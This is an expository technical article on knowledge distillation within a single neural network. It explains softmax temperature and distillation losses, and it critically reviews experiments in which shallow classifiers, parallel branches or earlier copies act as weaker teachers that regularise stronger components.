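# Knowledge distillation between a model's own components, and how a weaker component can regularise a stronger one

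## Soft targets, teachers and students inside one model

In machine learning, knowledge distillation trains one predictor, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually used for compression, where a small model acquires much of the accuracy of a large one that is slower and takes more compute to run. Self-distillation needs no separate large model. The teacher and student either have the same architecture or are parts or copies of a single network, such as an output attached halfway up the network and the final output.

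The idea goes back to 2006, when Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed a large ensemble (a group of models that pool their predictions) into one small model. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the version that most later work builds on and named it distillation. In one experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained only on the correct labels made 146 test errors, and a large, heavily regularised one made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's outputs, it made 74 errors.

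In some distillation experiments, a weaker component has served as the teacher of a stronger one, and in a number of them the stronger one improved. For years, most work on distillation had assumed a strong teacher and a weaker student. It is not obvious why a weaker teacher would help, and stating the problem properly takes a little mathematics.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

A network that sorts images into classes ends in one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For logits zᵢ it is

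pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, normally 1. Take three classes with logits (4, 2, 0). At temperature 1 the probabilities are about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), and at temperature 4 they are about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). The order of the classes never changes, so the top answer stays the same, but the distribution gets flatter as T rises and approaches one third for each class.

Ordinary training uses one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. A soft target is a full distribution over the classes, like either of the two just computed, so it also shows how plausible each wrong answer is. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being mistaken for a carrot. "Dark knowledge" is the usual name for the useful information in a teacher's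 outputs beyond the top answer. A well-trained network is often so confident that it gives wrong classes probabilities of a millionth or less, which are too small to have any real effect on training. Raising the temperature T makes them large enough to matter.

### The distillation loss

Training needs a number, the loss, that measures how far the network's output is from its target. The standard choice is cross-entropy. For a target distribution q and an output p it is

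H(q, p) = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

With a one-hot label, the loss reduces to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss at temperature 1 is −log 0.87, or about 0.14.

For soft targets, most papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the teacher's distribution, q. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) point out in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* that this term is constant when the teacher is fixed, so minimising the KL divergence is the same as minimising the cross-entropy. The order of the arguments matters. If the teacher's distribution comes first, the student has to give probability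 to every answer that the teacher considers reasonably likely, whereas if the student's comes first, it can concentrate on one of those answers and neglect the rest.

The distillation loss combines the two kinds of target. Write y for the one-hot label, t for the teacher's output and s for the student's:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, s) + α · KL(t ‖ s)

The mixing weight α ranges from 0, which gives ordinary training, to 1, which trains the student only on the teacher's outputs. The second term uses the same temperature for teacher and student, while the first uses temperature 1. The student also runs at temperature 1 after training. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels than on the soft targets.

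At high temperature, the student in effect copies the teacher's logits. The slope of the second term with respect to a student logit zᵢ is (sᵢ − tᵢ)/T. When T is large compared with the logits, exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. If both sets of logits also average zero, the slope is roughly (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where the vᵢ are the teacher's logits and N is the number of classes. Because the slope shrinks with the square of T, Hinton and colleagues multiply the second term by T². Otherwise, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the labels and the teacher.

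At temperature 1 the loss reduces, apart from a constant, to cross-entropy against a single blended target, (1 − α)y + αt. Label smoothing uses a uniform distribution in place of the teacher's. Suppose a confident student has the logits (4, 2, 0), the first class is correct, and a less certain teacher has the logits (2, 1, 0), which give probabilities of (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The slope of the loss with respect to each student logit is the student's probability minus the target's. On labels alone, the slope for the correct class is 0.87 − 1 = −0.13, so the next training step raises that logit. Further training keeps raising it, because softmax never reaches exactly 1. With α at 0.5, the blended target is (0.83, 0.12, 0.05) and the slope is 0.87 − 0.83, which is slightly positive, so the next step lowers the logit. The less certain teacher therefore limits the student's confidence. Only experiments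 can show whether this limit helps on new data.

### How a model can contain its own teacher

A component is any part or version of a model that can make a prediction by itself. There are four main ways to pair components as teacher and student.

The deep part of a network can teach the shallow part. In *Be Your Own Teacher*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) divided an image classifier into sections, attached an auxiliary classifier (an extra output, removable after training) to each intermediate section, and trained these outputs to match both the labels and the deepest output. Shallow classifiers can also supply soft targets for the deepest. In *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2019) tried teaching in each direction and in both at once. Their method treats the teacher's output as a constant, so the loss moves the student towards the teacher and not the reverse.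 But the two components share earlier layers, so changing those layers to improve one also alters the other.

*Competitive Distillation* (2025) describes deep mutual learning as an ensemble of students teaching one another. The students there are separate networks, but within one model they can be parallel branches or the sub-networks formed by randomly switching off some units during training.

Finally, an earlier copy of the network can teach a later one. The simplest way is to train a network fully, then train a new one of the same design on its predictions, and perhaps repeat. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analyse this loop in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. Other methods use a single training run. Corn and Weinshall's *VISTA* (2026) blends the one-hot label with a weighted average of predictions from past epochs (an epoch is one pass through the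 training data). The weight on this average starts at zero and grows during training, because the early copies' predictions are of little use.

Recent work on language models also uses "self-distillation" for methods in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra material in its input, such as a worked solution to the problem or an error message from a failed program. Robert and Qader (2026) review these methods in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. The teacher is no stronger than the student, but it has more information, so it is unsurprising that the student can learn from its outputs. It is harder to explain why a teacher without this advantage would help.

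### What "weaker" means

A teacher can be weaker than its student in depth, number of parameters, amount of training or accuracy. Components of one network usually differ in depth. Zhang and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and its four classifiers, from shallowest to deepest, reached 68, 74, 75 and 81 per cent accuracy. An earlier copy of a network differs from the later one in training. Yuan and colleagues stopped training an 18-layer network after one epoch on the same images, which gave them a teacher with 15 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for the same design fully trained.

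These measures can disagree. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained language models of four sizes on six amounts of text and scored them by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment), so lower is better. Their model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, scored 10.2, while the one with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, scored 10.3. Which is the weaker teacher depends on whether one compares parameter counts or perplexity, so a report that "a weak teacher helped" is ambiguous unless it names the measure.

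### Two claims about weak teachers

The literature contains two different claims about weak teachers, and they are easy to run together:

- (a) The student ends up better than its weak teacher.
- (b) A student that gets the weak teacher's outputs as well as the true labels ends up better than the same student with the true labels alone.

Claim (a) is the one behind the phrase "weak-to-strong generalisation". Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took language models up to GPT-4, trained them further on labels produced by much smaller models, and found that the students consistently beat their teachers. But the students had no access to the true labels. The measure of success was the share of the gap recovered:

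(student − weak teacher) / (same student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

On language tasks with GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2, the student typically recovered about half the gap. If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with true labels, recovering half the gap means a score of 70. Claim (a) holds because the student beats its teacher by ten points, but it also scores ten points lower than it would have with true labels. Comparing the student with its teacher is right for the question Burns and colleagues had in mind, how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, because true labels may not exist in that setting. The comparison does not show that adding a weak teacher is useful when true labels are available.

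For (b), the baseline has to be the same student at α = 0. Yuan and colleagues ran this comparison with their 15 per cent teacher. The student, a compact network called MobileNetV2, reached 68.4 per cent on labels alone and 70.7 per cent with the teacher added. The student also learned from the labels, so its 55-point lead over the teacher is unsurprising, but its 2.3-point gain over its own baseline needs explaining. Even a teacher this poor need not ruin training, because at temperature 1 and with α below one half, the correct class keeps the largest share of the blended target whatever the teacher outputs.

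Only (b) shows that a weak component regularises a strong one. Regularisation is any constraint on training that gives up some fit to the training data for better results on new data. Inside a single network, (a) is almost worthless as evidence, because a deep classifier normally outperforms a shallow one with or without distillation.

Even (b) needs care over the baseline. Lu and Liu used the same data order and random seed in both runs, which removes one source of luck. They also tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best, as is common, which slightly favours distillation when scores are noisy. Auxiliary classifiers usually have their own label loss, which changes the shared layers even if no component imitates another. Training them on true labels alone is called deep supervision, so a fair test of teaching between depths compares distillation with deep supervision as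 well as with the plain network.

### Overfitting, generalisation and robustness

Generalisation is performance on data not used in training. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's results on its training data and on new data. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, from the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, defines overfitting as a large generalisation gap. Hinton and colleagues trained a large speech-recognition network on 3 per cent of their recordings with ordinary labels. It classified 67.3 per cent of the training frames (short slices of sound) correctly, but only 44.5 per cent of the test frames. When soft targets replaced the labels, training accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent and test accuracy rose to 57.0 per cent. A worse fit to the training data with better results on new data is characteristic of regularisation, and Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when classifiers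 at different depths taught each other.

"Overfitting" also has a more literal sense, which is fitting the data more closely than one should expect to be possible, regardless of how well the model predicts new data. The statistical review *Deep learning* (2021) uses the word this way and stresses that large networks can overfit in this sense and still predict very well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the effect with simple linear models. A perfect score on the training set therefore does not prove that a network needs regularising, and the evidence has to come from new data.

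Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds up when its data are altered, faulty or unfamiliar, and there are at least four different tests of it. Adversarial inputs have been altered to make the model fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. Corrupted inputs have been degraded, for example by blur, noise or heavy compression, but not in order to fool the model. To test the effect of wrong labels, experimenters replace a share of the correct training labels with wrong ones, train on the result and test on clean data, which shows how far the network has memorised the errors. Shifted data come from a different source than the training data. For example, Lu and Liu trained on educational web pages and tested on eleven other collections, including program code, court cases and medical questions. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a teacher that reduces the effect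 of wrong labels may offer no protection against adversarial inputs.

### The puzzle

The difference in training data explains the result of the speech experiment. The teacher had trained on all of the recordings and the student on 3 per cent of them, so the soft targets passed on regularities from data that the student never had. The MNIST teacher had a similar but smaller advantage, because its training images included copies shifted by up to two pixels and the student's did not.

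Nothing like this is available when both components belong to one model and train on the same examples. As Mobahi and colleagues put it, self-distillation "does not receive any new information about the task". The teacher's outputs follow from the training set, the architecture and the random choices made during training, so anything they contain about the task was already in the student's data. If these outputs help, they must do so by changing which function the student learns, out of the many that fit the data.

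The benefit of distillation is harder to explain when the teacher is weaker than the student. The teacher has learned less from the same examples than the student could have learned alone, and its soft targets include its mistakes, which the student is then trained to copy. The student gains only if the change in its training helps it more than copying those mistakes harms it.

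## Classifiers at different depths teaching each other

An auxiliary classifier can affect the final output by changing the layers it shares with the final classifier and, if it acts as a teacher, by changing that classifier's target. Only the effect on the target is relevant to whether a weaker component's soft targets can regularise a stronger one. Three methods from 2019 combine the two effects differently, and one of them was also tested with the direction of teaching reversed.

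### Three training schemes

Zhang and colleagues usually work with four sections. The branch after each of the first three has a bottleneck layer, which brings the features at that depth into the same shape as those at the end of the network, and a layer that computes the logits. One pass of an image through the network then gives four predictions. With y again standing for the one-hot label, write sᵢ for the output of classifier i and Fᵢ for the features it uses, and let C mark the deepest classifier. Each shallow classifier has the loss

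(1 − α) · H(y, sᵢ) + α · D(sᵢ, s_C) + λ · ‖Fᵢ − F_C‖²

where D is the KL divergence between the two outputs. The last term pulls the shallow features towards the deep ones, and λ sets its weight. For the deepest classifier, Zhang and colleagues set both α and λ to zero, which leaves only H(y, s_C). Its targets are therefore the labels alone, and it can gain from the scheme only through the layers it shares with the other classifiers.

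In the scheme of Sun and colleagues, every classifier has the ordinary label loss. For each chosen pair of a teacher m and a student n, they add the cross-entropy H(s_m, s_n). All the terms have equal weight, and the temperature is 1. Suppose there are two auxiliary classifiers, with outputs a and b, and both teach the final one. The loss at the final output s is then

H(y, s) + H(a, s) + H(b, s) = 3 · H((y + a + b)/3, s)

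because cross-entropy is linear in its target. The final classifier trains on a blend that gives the label only one third of the weight, which corresponds to a mixing weight of two thirds.

Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *MSD*, also let every classifier teach every other. They had noticed that of the CIFAR-100 test images that the first classifier of one network got right, about a quarter defeated all the later classifiers. An early classifier can therefore have something to teach a more accurate one. Their loss has three parts:

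- the label losses of all the classifiers, with weight 1 − α;
- the KL divergences between all pairs, with weight α, averaged over each student's teachers;
- a feature loss like that of Zhang and colleagues, which helps the early classifiers at the start. A large weight on it may do harm later, so the weight falls during training along a cosine curve.

### The direction test

Sun and colleagues attached two auxiliary classifiers to ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network in which each block adds its output to its input, and varied which classifiers taught which. They used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The plain network reached 68.94 per cent accuracy.

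| Training of ResNet-18 | Gain over the plain network (points) |
|---|---|
| Deep supervision, no teaching | 0.60 |
| Deep classifiers teach shallow ones | 0.50 |
| Shallow classifiers teach deep ones | 2.22 |
| Both directions | 2.38 |

Teaching from deep to shallow did no better than deep supervision, but teaching from shallow to deep gave nearly all the benefit of the full method. Sun and colleagues report only one figure per setting on ImageNet, with no spread across runs, so the differences of 0.10 and 0.16 points could easily be chance, though the gap between 0.50 and 2.22 is much less likely to be.

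A possible explanation, based on the losses, is that the final classifier receives soft targets only in the last two rows of the table. When deep classifiers teach shallow ones, it still trains on one-hot labels. Another experiment in the paper is consistent with this, although its teacher was a separate, stronger network, a fully trained ResNet-50. The gain was 1.68 points when the final classifier received that teacher's soft targets, with deep supervision elsewhere, but 0.74, barely above deep supervision alone, when the two auxiliary classifiers received them instead.

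The full method also behaves like a regulariser. Sun and colleagues compared it with plain training and deep supervision on ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, and it gave the highest training error and the lowest test error on all three networks. Its gain over plain training shrank with depth, from 2.38 points to 1.94 and 1.47.

Sun and colleagues also trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after replacing half of the training labels with wrong ones. The plain network's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.62 to 82.07 per cent. Accuracy was lower still with deep supervision, at 80.47 per cent, while the full method reached 83.73 per cent. With 80 per cent of the labels wrong, the full method reached 67.19 per cent, about 2.5 points above the plain network and 2.3 above deep supervision.

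Teaching could produce this result through the blended target. Suppose a picture of a dog has the label "cat", and both auxiliary classifiers give "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "cat" 0.1. The final classifier's target is then 0.47 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat", so it favours the correct class despite the wrong label. This works only while the auxiliary classifiers, which also train on the wrong label, have not memorised it. Sun and colleagues did not measure how often this was the case. The gain of 1.7 points over the plain network at 50 per cent corruption is also small compared with the 12.6 points that the plain network lost because of the wrong labels.

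They do offer some mathematics for the benefit of agreement between classifiers. Take two outputs g₁ and g₂ computed from the same features z, and suppose that data augmentation (random shifts and crops of the training images) moves z by small random amounts with mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over these movements, a penalty of half the squared difference between the outputs is approximately

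½‖g₁(z) − g₂(z)‖² + ½σ²‖∂g₁/∂z − ∂g₂/∂z‖²

The second term is new, and requires the two classifiers to agree on both the answer and how it should change when the features change. It penalises a classifier for relying on a quirk of the features that the other ignores. The proof covers only regression with a squared loss, though, and it treats the two outputs alike, so it doesn't explain why teaching should work better in one direction than the other.

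### Whether the shallow teachers were weaker

The auxiliary classifiers in the direction test were unusually powerful, so the test doesn't prove that weak classifiers improved a strong one. ResNet-18 has four main stages. One branch left the network after the third stage and had its own version of the fourth, with the same number of blocks and twice the width. When Sun and colleagues trained this route through the network on its own, it reached 69.31 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.94 for the plain network. The other branch, which left after the second stage, reached 68.11 on its own. So one of the two "shallow" teachers was more accurate than its student, and the other was only 0.8 points less accurate. After joint training in both directions, the wide branch was still ahead of the final classifier, by 72.54 to 71.32.

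Their runs with a single auxiliary classifier, again teaching in both directions, are better evidence about weak teachers. The stronger branch, after the third stage, raised the final classifier's accuracy by 1.42 points. The weaker one, after the second stage, raised it by 1.76, and a branch after the first stage raised it by 1.70. So the more accurate branch did not help the final classifier more. But moving a branch also changes which shared layers its label loss affects, and they did not test deep supervision alone at each position to separate the two effects.

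Lee and Lee (2021), in *Students are the Best Teacher*, found a similar pattern when they kept the branches fixed and varied which classifiers formed the teacher. They attached three small auxiliary classifiers to ResNet-18, trained it on CIFAR-100, and used the average logits of a chosen group of classifiers as the target for every classifier, including the final one. The final classifier's accuracy was 78.31 per cent when it was the only teacher. Adding the deepest auxiliary classifier, which was almost as accurate, to the average barely changed this (78.25). Adding the shallowest instead, which was about five points less accurate, raised it to 78.80, and averaging all four raised it to 79.25.

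Lee and Lee attribute this to diversity. The shallowest classifier shares the fewest layers with the final one. When Lee and Lee trained the network on labels alone, it disagreed with the final classifier on many more test images than the deepest auxiliary classifier did. An average of predictors is usually more accurate when they fail on different images. Weakness alone did not help, since a teacher made of the three auxiliary classifiers without the final one gave only 78.47. These differences are also small. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 79 per cent has a standard error of about 0.4 points, before counting any variation between training runs.

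### How much of the gain comes from extra supervision

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came from training the auxiliary classifiers on the labels, which is known as deep supervision. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 scored 77.09 per cent with plain training, 78.38 with deep supervision and 78.64 with distillation from the deepest classifier. Across their four ResNets, from 18 to 152 layers, deep supervision improved the final classifier by between 1.29 and 3.03 points, and distillation added between 0.22 and 0.29 more. This extra gain was positive for all four networks, which suggests that it is not pure chance. But Zhang and colleagues attribute part of it to the bottleneck layers in their branches, so distillation itself may contribute even less.

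This result fits the direction test. The deepest classifier gets no distillation loss in this scheme, so better teaching of the shallow classifiers can affect it only by improving the shared layers. The shallow classifiers receive the soft targets directly, and they gained more. In the two largest networks, distillation raised the second classifier's score by 1.86 and 1.68 points over deep supervision.

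Lee and Lee compared both kinds of teaching more cleanly by rerunning them in networks with identical branches. Across four networks on CIFAR-100, deep supervision raised the final classifier's accuracy by an average of 1.5 points over plain training. Distilling the final classifier into the others with the KL divergence added another 0.1 points on average, ranging from a loss of 0.56 in ResNet-18 to a gain of 0.88 in ResNet-50. When all the classifiers, including the final one, instead had to match their average, the mean gain over deep supervision was 0.9 points. The final classifier benefited much more reliably when it received soft targets of its own. When the classifiers were trained on labels, their average was more accurate than the final classifier alone, so this teacher was not weak.

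On ImageNet, however, Lee and Lee's method beat deep supervision by only 0.20 points with ResNet-18 and 0.15 with ResNet-50, whereas Sun and colleagues' method beat the same kind of baseline by 1.78 and 1.56. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the size of the branches, which Lee and Lee deliberately kept small, while those of Sun and colleagues were nearly complete networks.

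Branch design also undermines the main comparison in *MSD*. Luan and colleagues report 80.26 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.64 for the method of Zhang and colleagues, and attribute the difference to letting all the classifiers teach. But they took the second figure from the earlier paper, and their own branches were larger, with three extra blocks for the first classifier, two for the second and one for the third. Their first classifier scored 78.93 per cent, 11 points above its counterpart in the earlier work and nearly two points above the whole network under plain training. These figures therefore don't show how much the teaching contributed.

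Their experiments with MSDNet, a network designed to have several classifiers, avoid this problem because the architecture stayed the same. In one version, the final classifier's accuracy rose from 73.63 per cent with label losses alone to 74.93 with teaching between all pairs of classifiers. In another, it rose from 74.75 to 75.09. The first classifiers gained about two points each. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two directions of teaching, or the effect of teaching from that of the feature loss.

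Sun and colleagues have the strongest evidence that soft targets improve on deep supervision alone. They trained eight network configurations on CIFAR-100, five times each. Deep supervision improved on plain training by 0.08 to 0.92 points, and having the classifiers teach each other in both directions added a further 0.67 to 3.08 points.

### Where auxiliary classifiers do harm

The method can fail completely depending on the size of the branches. Sun and colleagues tried five designs with ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100, where the plain network's error was 29.97 per cent.

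| Auxiliary branches | Error with deep supervision (%) | Error with teaching in both directions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling and two simple layers | 31.85 | 35.09 |
| The same plus one convolutional layer | 30.24 | 32.52 |
| Blocks like the network's own, but narrower | 29.52 | 29.18 |
| Blocks like the network's own, but fewer | 29.39 | 28.69 |
| Full design | 29.89 | 26.81 |

Deep supervision performs about the same with each of the designs in the last three rows, whereas teaching improves steadily as the branches become more capable. With the simplest branches, the label losses lowered the final classifier's accuracy by 1.9 points, presumably because they force the early layers to produce features that a very simple classifier can use. Teaching lowered it by another 3.2 points. A mixing weight of two thirds leaves the final classifier poorly protected against bad teachers, because the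 correct class may not have the largest share of the target. The results therefore contradict any general claim that weak components make good regularisers. The exact cause is uncertain, because Sun and colleagues kept the weights fixed, and a lower mixing weight might have made even these teachers harmless.

The good branches make training much slower. Training ResNet-18 on ImageNet with eight graphics processors took about 20 hours without branches and 37 hours with them. Deep supervision took almost as long as the full method, so the extra time comes mostly from the branches rather than the teaching. With the branches removed after training, the network runs no slower than one trained without them.

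Auxiliary classifiers can also hold back the final one late in training. After training with their method had converged, Zhang and colleagues continued to train the deepest classifier in the ordinary way, without the shallow ones, and gained a further 0.3 to 0.7 points. This gain is larger than the 0.2 to 0.3 points that distillation had added to deep supervision. They suggest that the shallow classifiers first guide the network to a flat minimum, a solution that small changes to the weights barely affect, and then prevent the deepest classifier from converging fully.

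Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, studied the same conflict at the beginning of training. They compared three schedules, using only label losses. In the first, they trained the main network alone, froze it and then fitted the auxiliary classifiers, which therefore could not affect it. In the second, they trained everything together from the start. In the third, they trained the main network alone first, then everything together. The figures are percentage accuracies with the full computing budget.

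| Network and data | Main network, then frozen | All together | Main network, then all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 73.79 | 74.17 | 75.88 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 71.61 | 68.39 | 71.20 |
| Larger vision transformer, already trained on ImageNet, then CIFAR-100 | 89.95 | 87.85 | 88.23 |

Extra supervision helped the ResNet, especially when it was added after the main network had been trained. It made the small vision transformer (an image classifier with the architecture also used in language models) 3.2 points worse when applied from the start, but training the main network first removed most of that drop. For the larger transformer, which was pretrained on ImageNet, training the main network first did not eliminate the drop. The benefit of deep supervision in the ResNets of 2019 therefore does not carry over to every network. The last row is the most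 relevant of the three because most applications now also start from a pretrained model.

Kubaty and colleagues found that classifiers in the middle of the network had the most influence on the shared layers when everything trained together from the start, while the deepest classifiers had the most when the main network was trained separately first. Training the main network first is the better schedule, but giving the deeper classifiers more weight in the loss can partly substitute for it. In a ResNet-50 that trained all at once, this weighting raised accuracy at full budget by about one point.

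Some of the 2.22 points in the direction test might come from a change in how the losses are balanced rather than from the content of the soft targets. When shallow classifiers teach deep ones, the final output has three loss terms instead of one, so the final classifier accounts for a larger share of the total loss. A run with deep supervision and a larger weight on the final label loss would have settled this, but Sun and colleagues do not report one.

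### Early-exit networks

Most later work on auxiliary classifiers aims instead to save computation on easy inputs. An early-exit network keeps these classifiers after training, and when one of them is confident enough about an input, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. The shallow classifiers are the ones that need improvement, so deeper classifiers normally teach them. In *Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks* (2019), for example, the last classifier teaches all the earlier ones. *Consistency Training of Multi-exit Architectures for Sensor Data* (2021) notes that such losses cannot improve the last exit, which agrees with the small effects found there by Zhang and colleagues and by Lee and Lee.

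Language models use the same arrangement. The framework in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) has only one shallow exit, because training many exits together lowers performance. Its shallow layers learn to match hidden states from the full model. *Practice Makes Fluent* (2026) studies looped models, which pass a text through the same block of layers several times and can make a prediction after each pass. The model's prediction after the first pass is the student, and it learns to match the teacher, a frozen copy's prediction after the last pass. The student trains on text it generated itself, and the loss gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident.

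Deep-to-shallow teaching can also serve purposes other than improving exits. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) examines facts that a language model memorises during further training but cannot use in other contexts. It attributes this failure to the model storing the facts in late layers, where the middle layers that would need them cannot access them. The proposed remedy trains the representation halfway up the model to match the one at three-quarters of its depth. If this explanation is right, the later layer contains information that the earlier one lacks, so the method relies on transferring that information and needs no regularising effect from a weak teacher.

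Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, explain mathematically why label losses at intermediate exits make shallow exits accurate. They treat a ResNet as a system that changes over time, with each block as one time step and the weights as the controls. Joint training minimises the final loss plus γ times the loss at every intermediate exit, which penalises the network at each exit where its answer is still poor.

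The argument has three steps. First, they assume that some infinitely deep network could achieve an intermediate loss of at most βρᵏ after block k, with ρ below 1, which means that the achievable loss falls exponentially with depth. Second, adding up these losses gives an upper limit on the total training objective of a finite network,

J = γβ/(1 − ρ) + β + δ

where δ is how far training stops short of the optimum. This limit does not depend on the number of layers. Third, each exit whose loss exceeds some level ε adds at least γε to the total, so there can be at most J/(γε) such exits. With β = 4, ρ = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and perfect training, J is 8, and at most 32 exits can have a loss above 0.5, whether the network has 50 blocks or 500.

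The theorem applies only to the training data, and fitting that data faster is not regularisation. In Püttschneider and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, exits after every sixth block gave slightly better test accuracy than exits after every block. Test loss fell with depth and then rose, because the network became increasingly confident about the test images it misclassified. Intermediate label losses seem to help the network fit whatever labels it has, which may be why deep supervision did worse than plain training when half the labels were wrong. When 80 per cent were wrong, however, deep supervision did about 0.2 points better.

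Soft targets can also protect shallow exits while the rest of the network changes. Zniber, Karrakchou and Ghogho (2026), in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity in Sequentially Trained Early-Exiting Neural Networks*, train the main network first and then add exits one at a time, from shallow to deep. In one version of their method, each existing exit is trained to match the predictions it made before the newest exit was added, so its teacher is an earlier copy of itself. With a quarter of the full computing budget, ResNet-34 reached 70.71 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.84 when all the exits trained together. With the full budget it was slightly worse, at 73.55 against 74.17, and MSDNet lost 2.7 points. Zniber and colleagues attribute the loss to the method's limits on how later training can change the earlier layers. Using the shallow classifiers' predictions to teach the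 deepest one improved the final output, but preserving those predictions did not.

Distillation from a separate network can make early exits useless. In *LEAP*, Kapadia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined language models that turn sentences into numerical representations and stop early once the representation barely changes from one layer to the next. Many compact models of this kind were trained to match each of their layers to a corresponding layer of a larger teacher. This spreads the teacher's computation evenly across the student's layers, so the representation keeps changing until the end. One such model never stopped early, and another did so on at most 0.7 per cent of inputs. A third model, trained to match only the teacher's final output, stopped early on up to 71.5 per cent of inputs.

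Kapadia and colleagues restored the early exits by adding a loss that pulls intermediate layers towards the final representations of both the teacher and the student itself. In a 12-layer model, 91.9 per cent of inputs stopped by layer 7, and processing one input at a time became 1.61 times as fast. The score on a sentence-similarity test fell from 0.777 to 0.760. A model with a fixed depth of seven layers scored 0.792, so the early exits had no clear advantage on this task.

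A teacher's mistakes are a problem in early-exit training too. *ERDE* (Guidez, Alpou and colleagues, 2025) distils one early-exit network into a smaller one, with each exit of the teacher guiding the matching exit of the student. When the teacher is wrong, the student's intermediate exits do not copy it. An extra loss term trains them to spread their probability over the classes instead, so that the student is less likely to stop early with a wrong answer. The final exit copies the teacher even when it is wrong, because it has to give an answer however uncertain it is. On three datasets of small images, this method improved on ordinary distillation, in some cases by more than one point.

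When deeper exits teach shallower ones, the last exit has no teacher. *SAFE-KD* (2026) adds one, a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the network's weights during training. Every exit learns from this copy and from the labels, and the earlier exits also learn from the last one.

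## Parallel branches, random sub-networks and recent copies as teachers

Two components with about the same depth and accuracy can teach each other, even though neither is obviously better, as long as they give different probabilities for the same example. The difference can come from separate weights, from random changes to one set of weights, or from making the two predictions some training steps apart.

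### Two networks that teach each other

The precedent uses two separate networks. In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) trained both from scratch on the same images, with different random starting weights. If s₁ and s₂ are their outputs, the losses are

L₁ = H(y, s₁) + KL(s₂ ‖ s₁)

L₂ = H(y, s₂) + KL(s₁ ‖ s₂)

Each loss updates only its own network, so no gradient passes into the network acting as teacher. Both networks eventually classify every training image correctly, but their different starting points leave them with different probabilities for the wrong classes. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues think the networks learn from each other's probabilities for these classes. Mutual teaching also made the outputs much less confident. Entropy measures how widely predictions spread over the classes, and a 32-layer ResNet's average entropy on its training images was 1.71 with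 a partner and 0.26 without.

They tried several partners for a large network with 36.5 million parameters on CIFAR-100.

| Partner | Partner's accuracy when trained alone (%) | Large network's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.69 |
| ResNet-32 | 68.99 | 78.96 |
| MobileNet | 73.65 | 80.28 |
| Another network of the same design | 78.69 | 80.28 |

MobileNet is five points weaker than the large network but helped it as much as an equal partner did. The baseline is the same large network trained on labels alone, so this supports claim (b), although the two networks are separate. MobileNet also improved during joint training, to 77.39 per cent, so by the end it was not a very weak teacher. ResNet-32, which is ten points weaker, made almost no difference. The table reports one figure per pair, without the spread across runs.

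Zhang, Xiang and colleagues found with five MobileNets that a student did worse when it matched the average of its peers than when it matched each peer separately. They attribute this to the average giving the correct class too high a probability, but their formulas don't support that explanation. Matching several teachers separately has the same effect on training as matching the mean of their probabilities, as with Sun and colleagues' blended target. The difference must come from something the formulas leave out, such as averaging logits instead of probabilities, or from chance.

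### Branches with a shared trunk

Training two networks takes twice the compute of training one. *Knowledge Distillation by On-the-Fly Native Ensemble* (Lan, Zhu and Gong, 2018) instead gives one network three copies of its last block. These branches share all the earlier layers, but each has its own weights. For each image, a small trainable gate assigns a weight gᵢ to each branch, and the teacher's logits are the weighted sum of the branches' logits, Σᵢ gᵢzᵢ. Every branch has a label loss and a KL loss towards the teacher at temperature 3, and the teacher has a label loss too. All of these losses also train the shared layers. Two of the branches can be removed after training.

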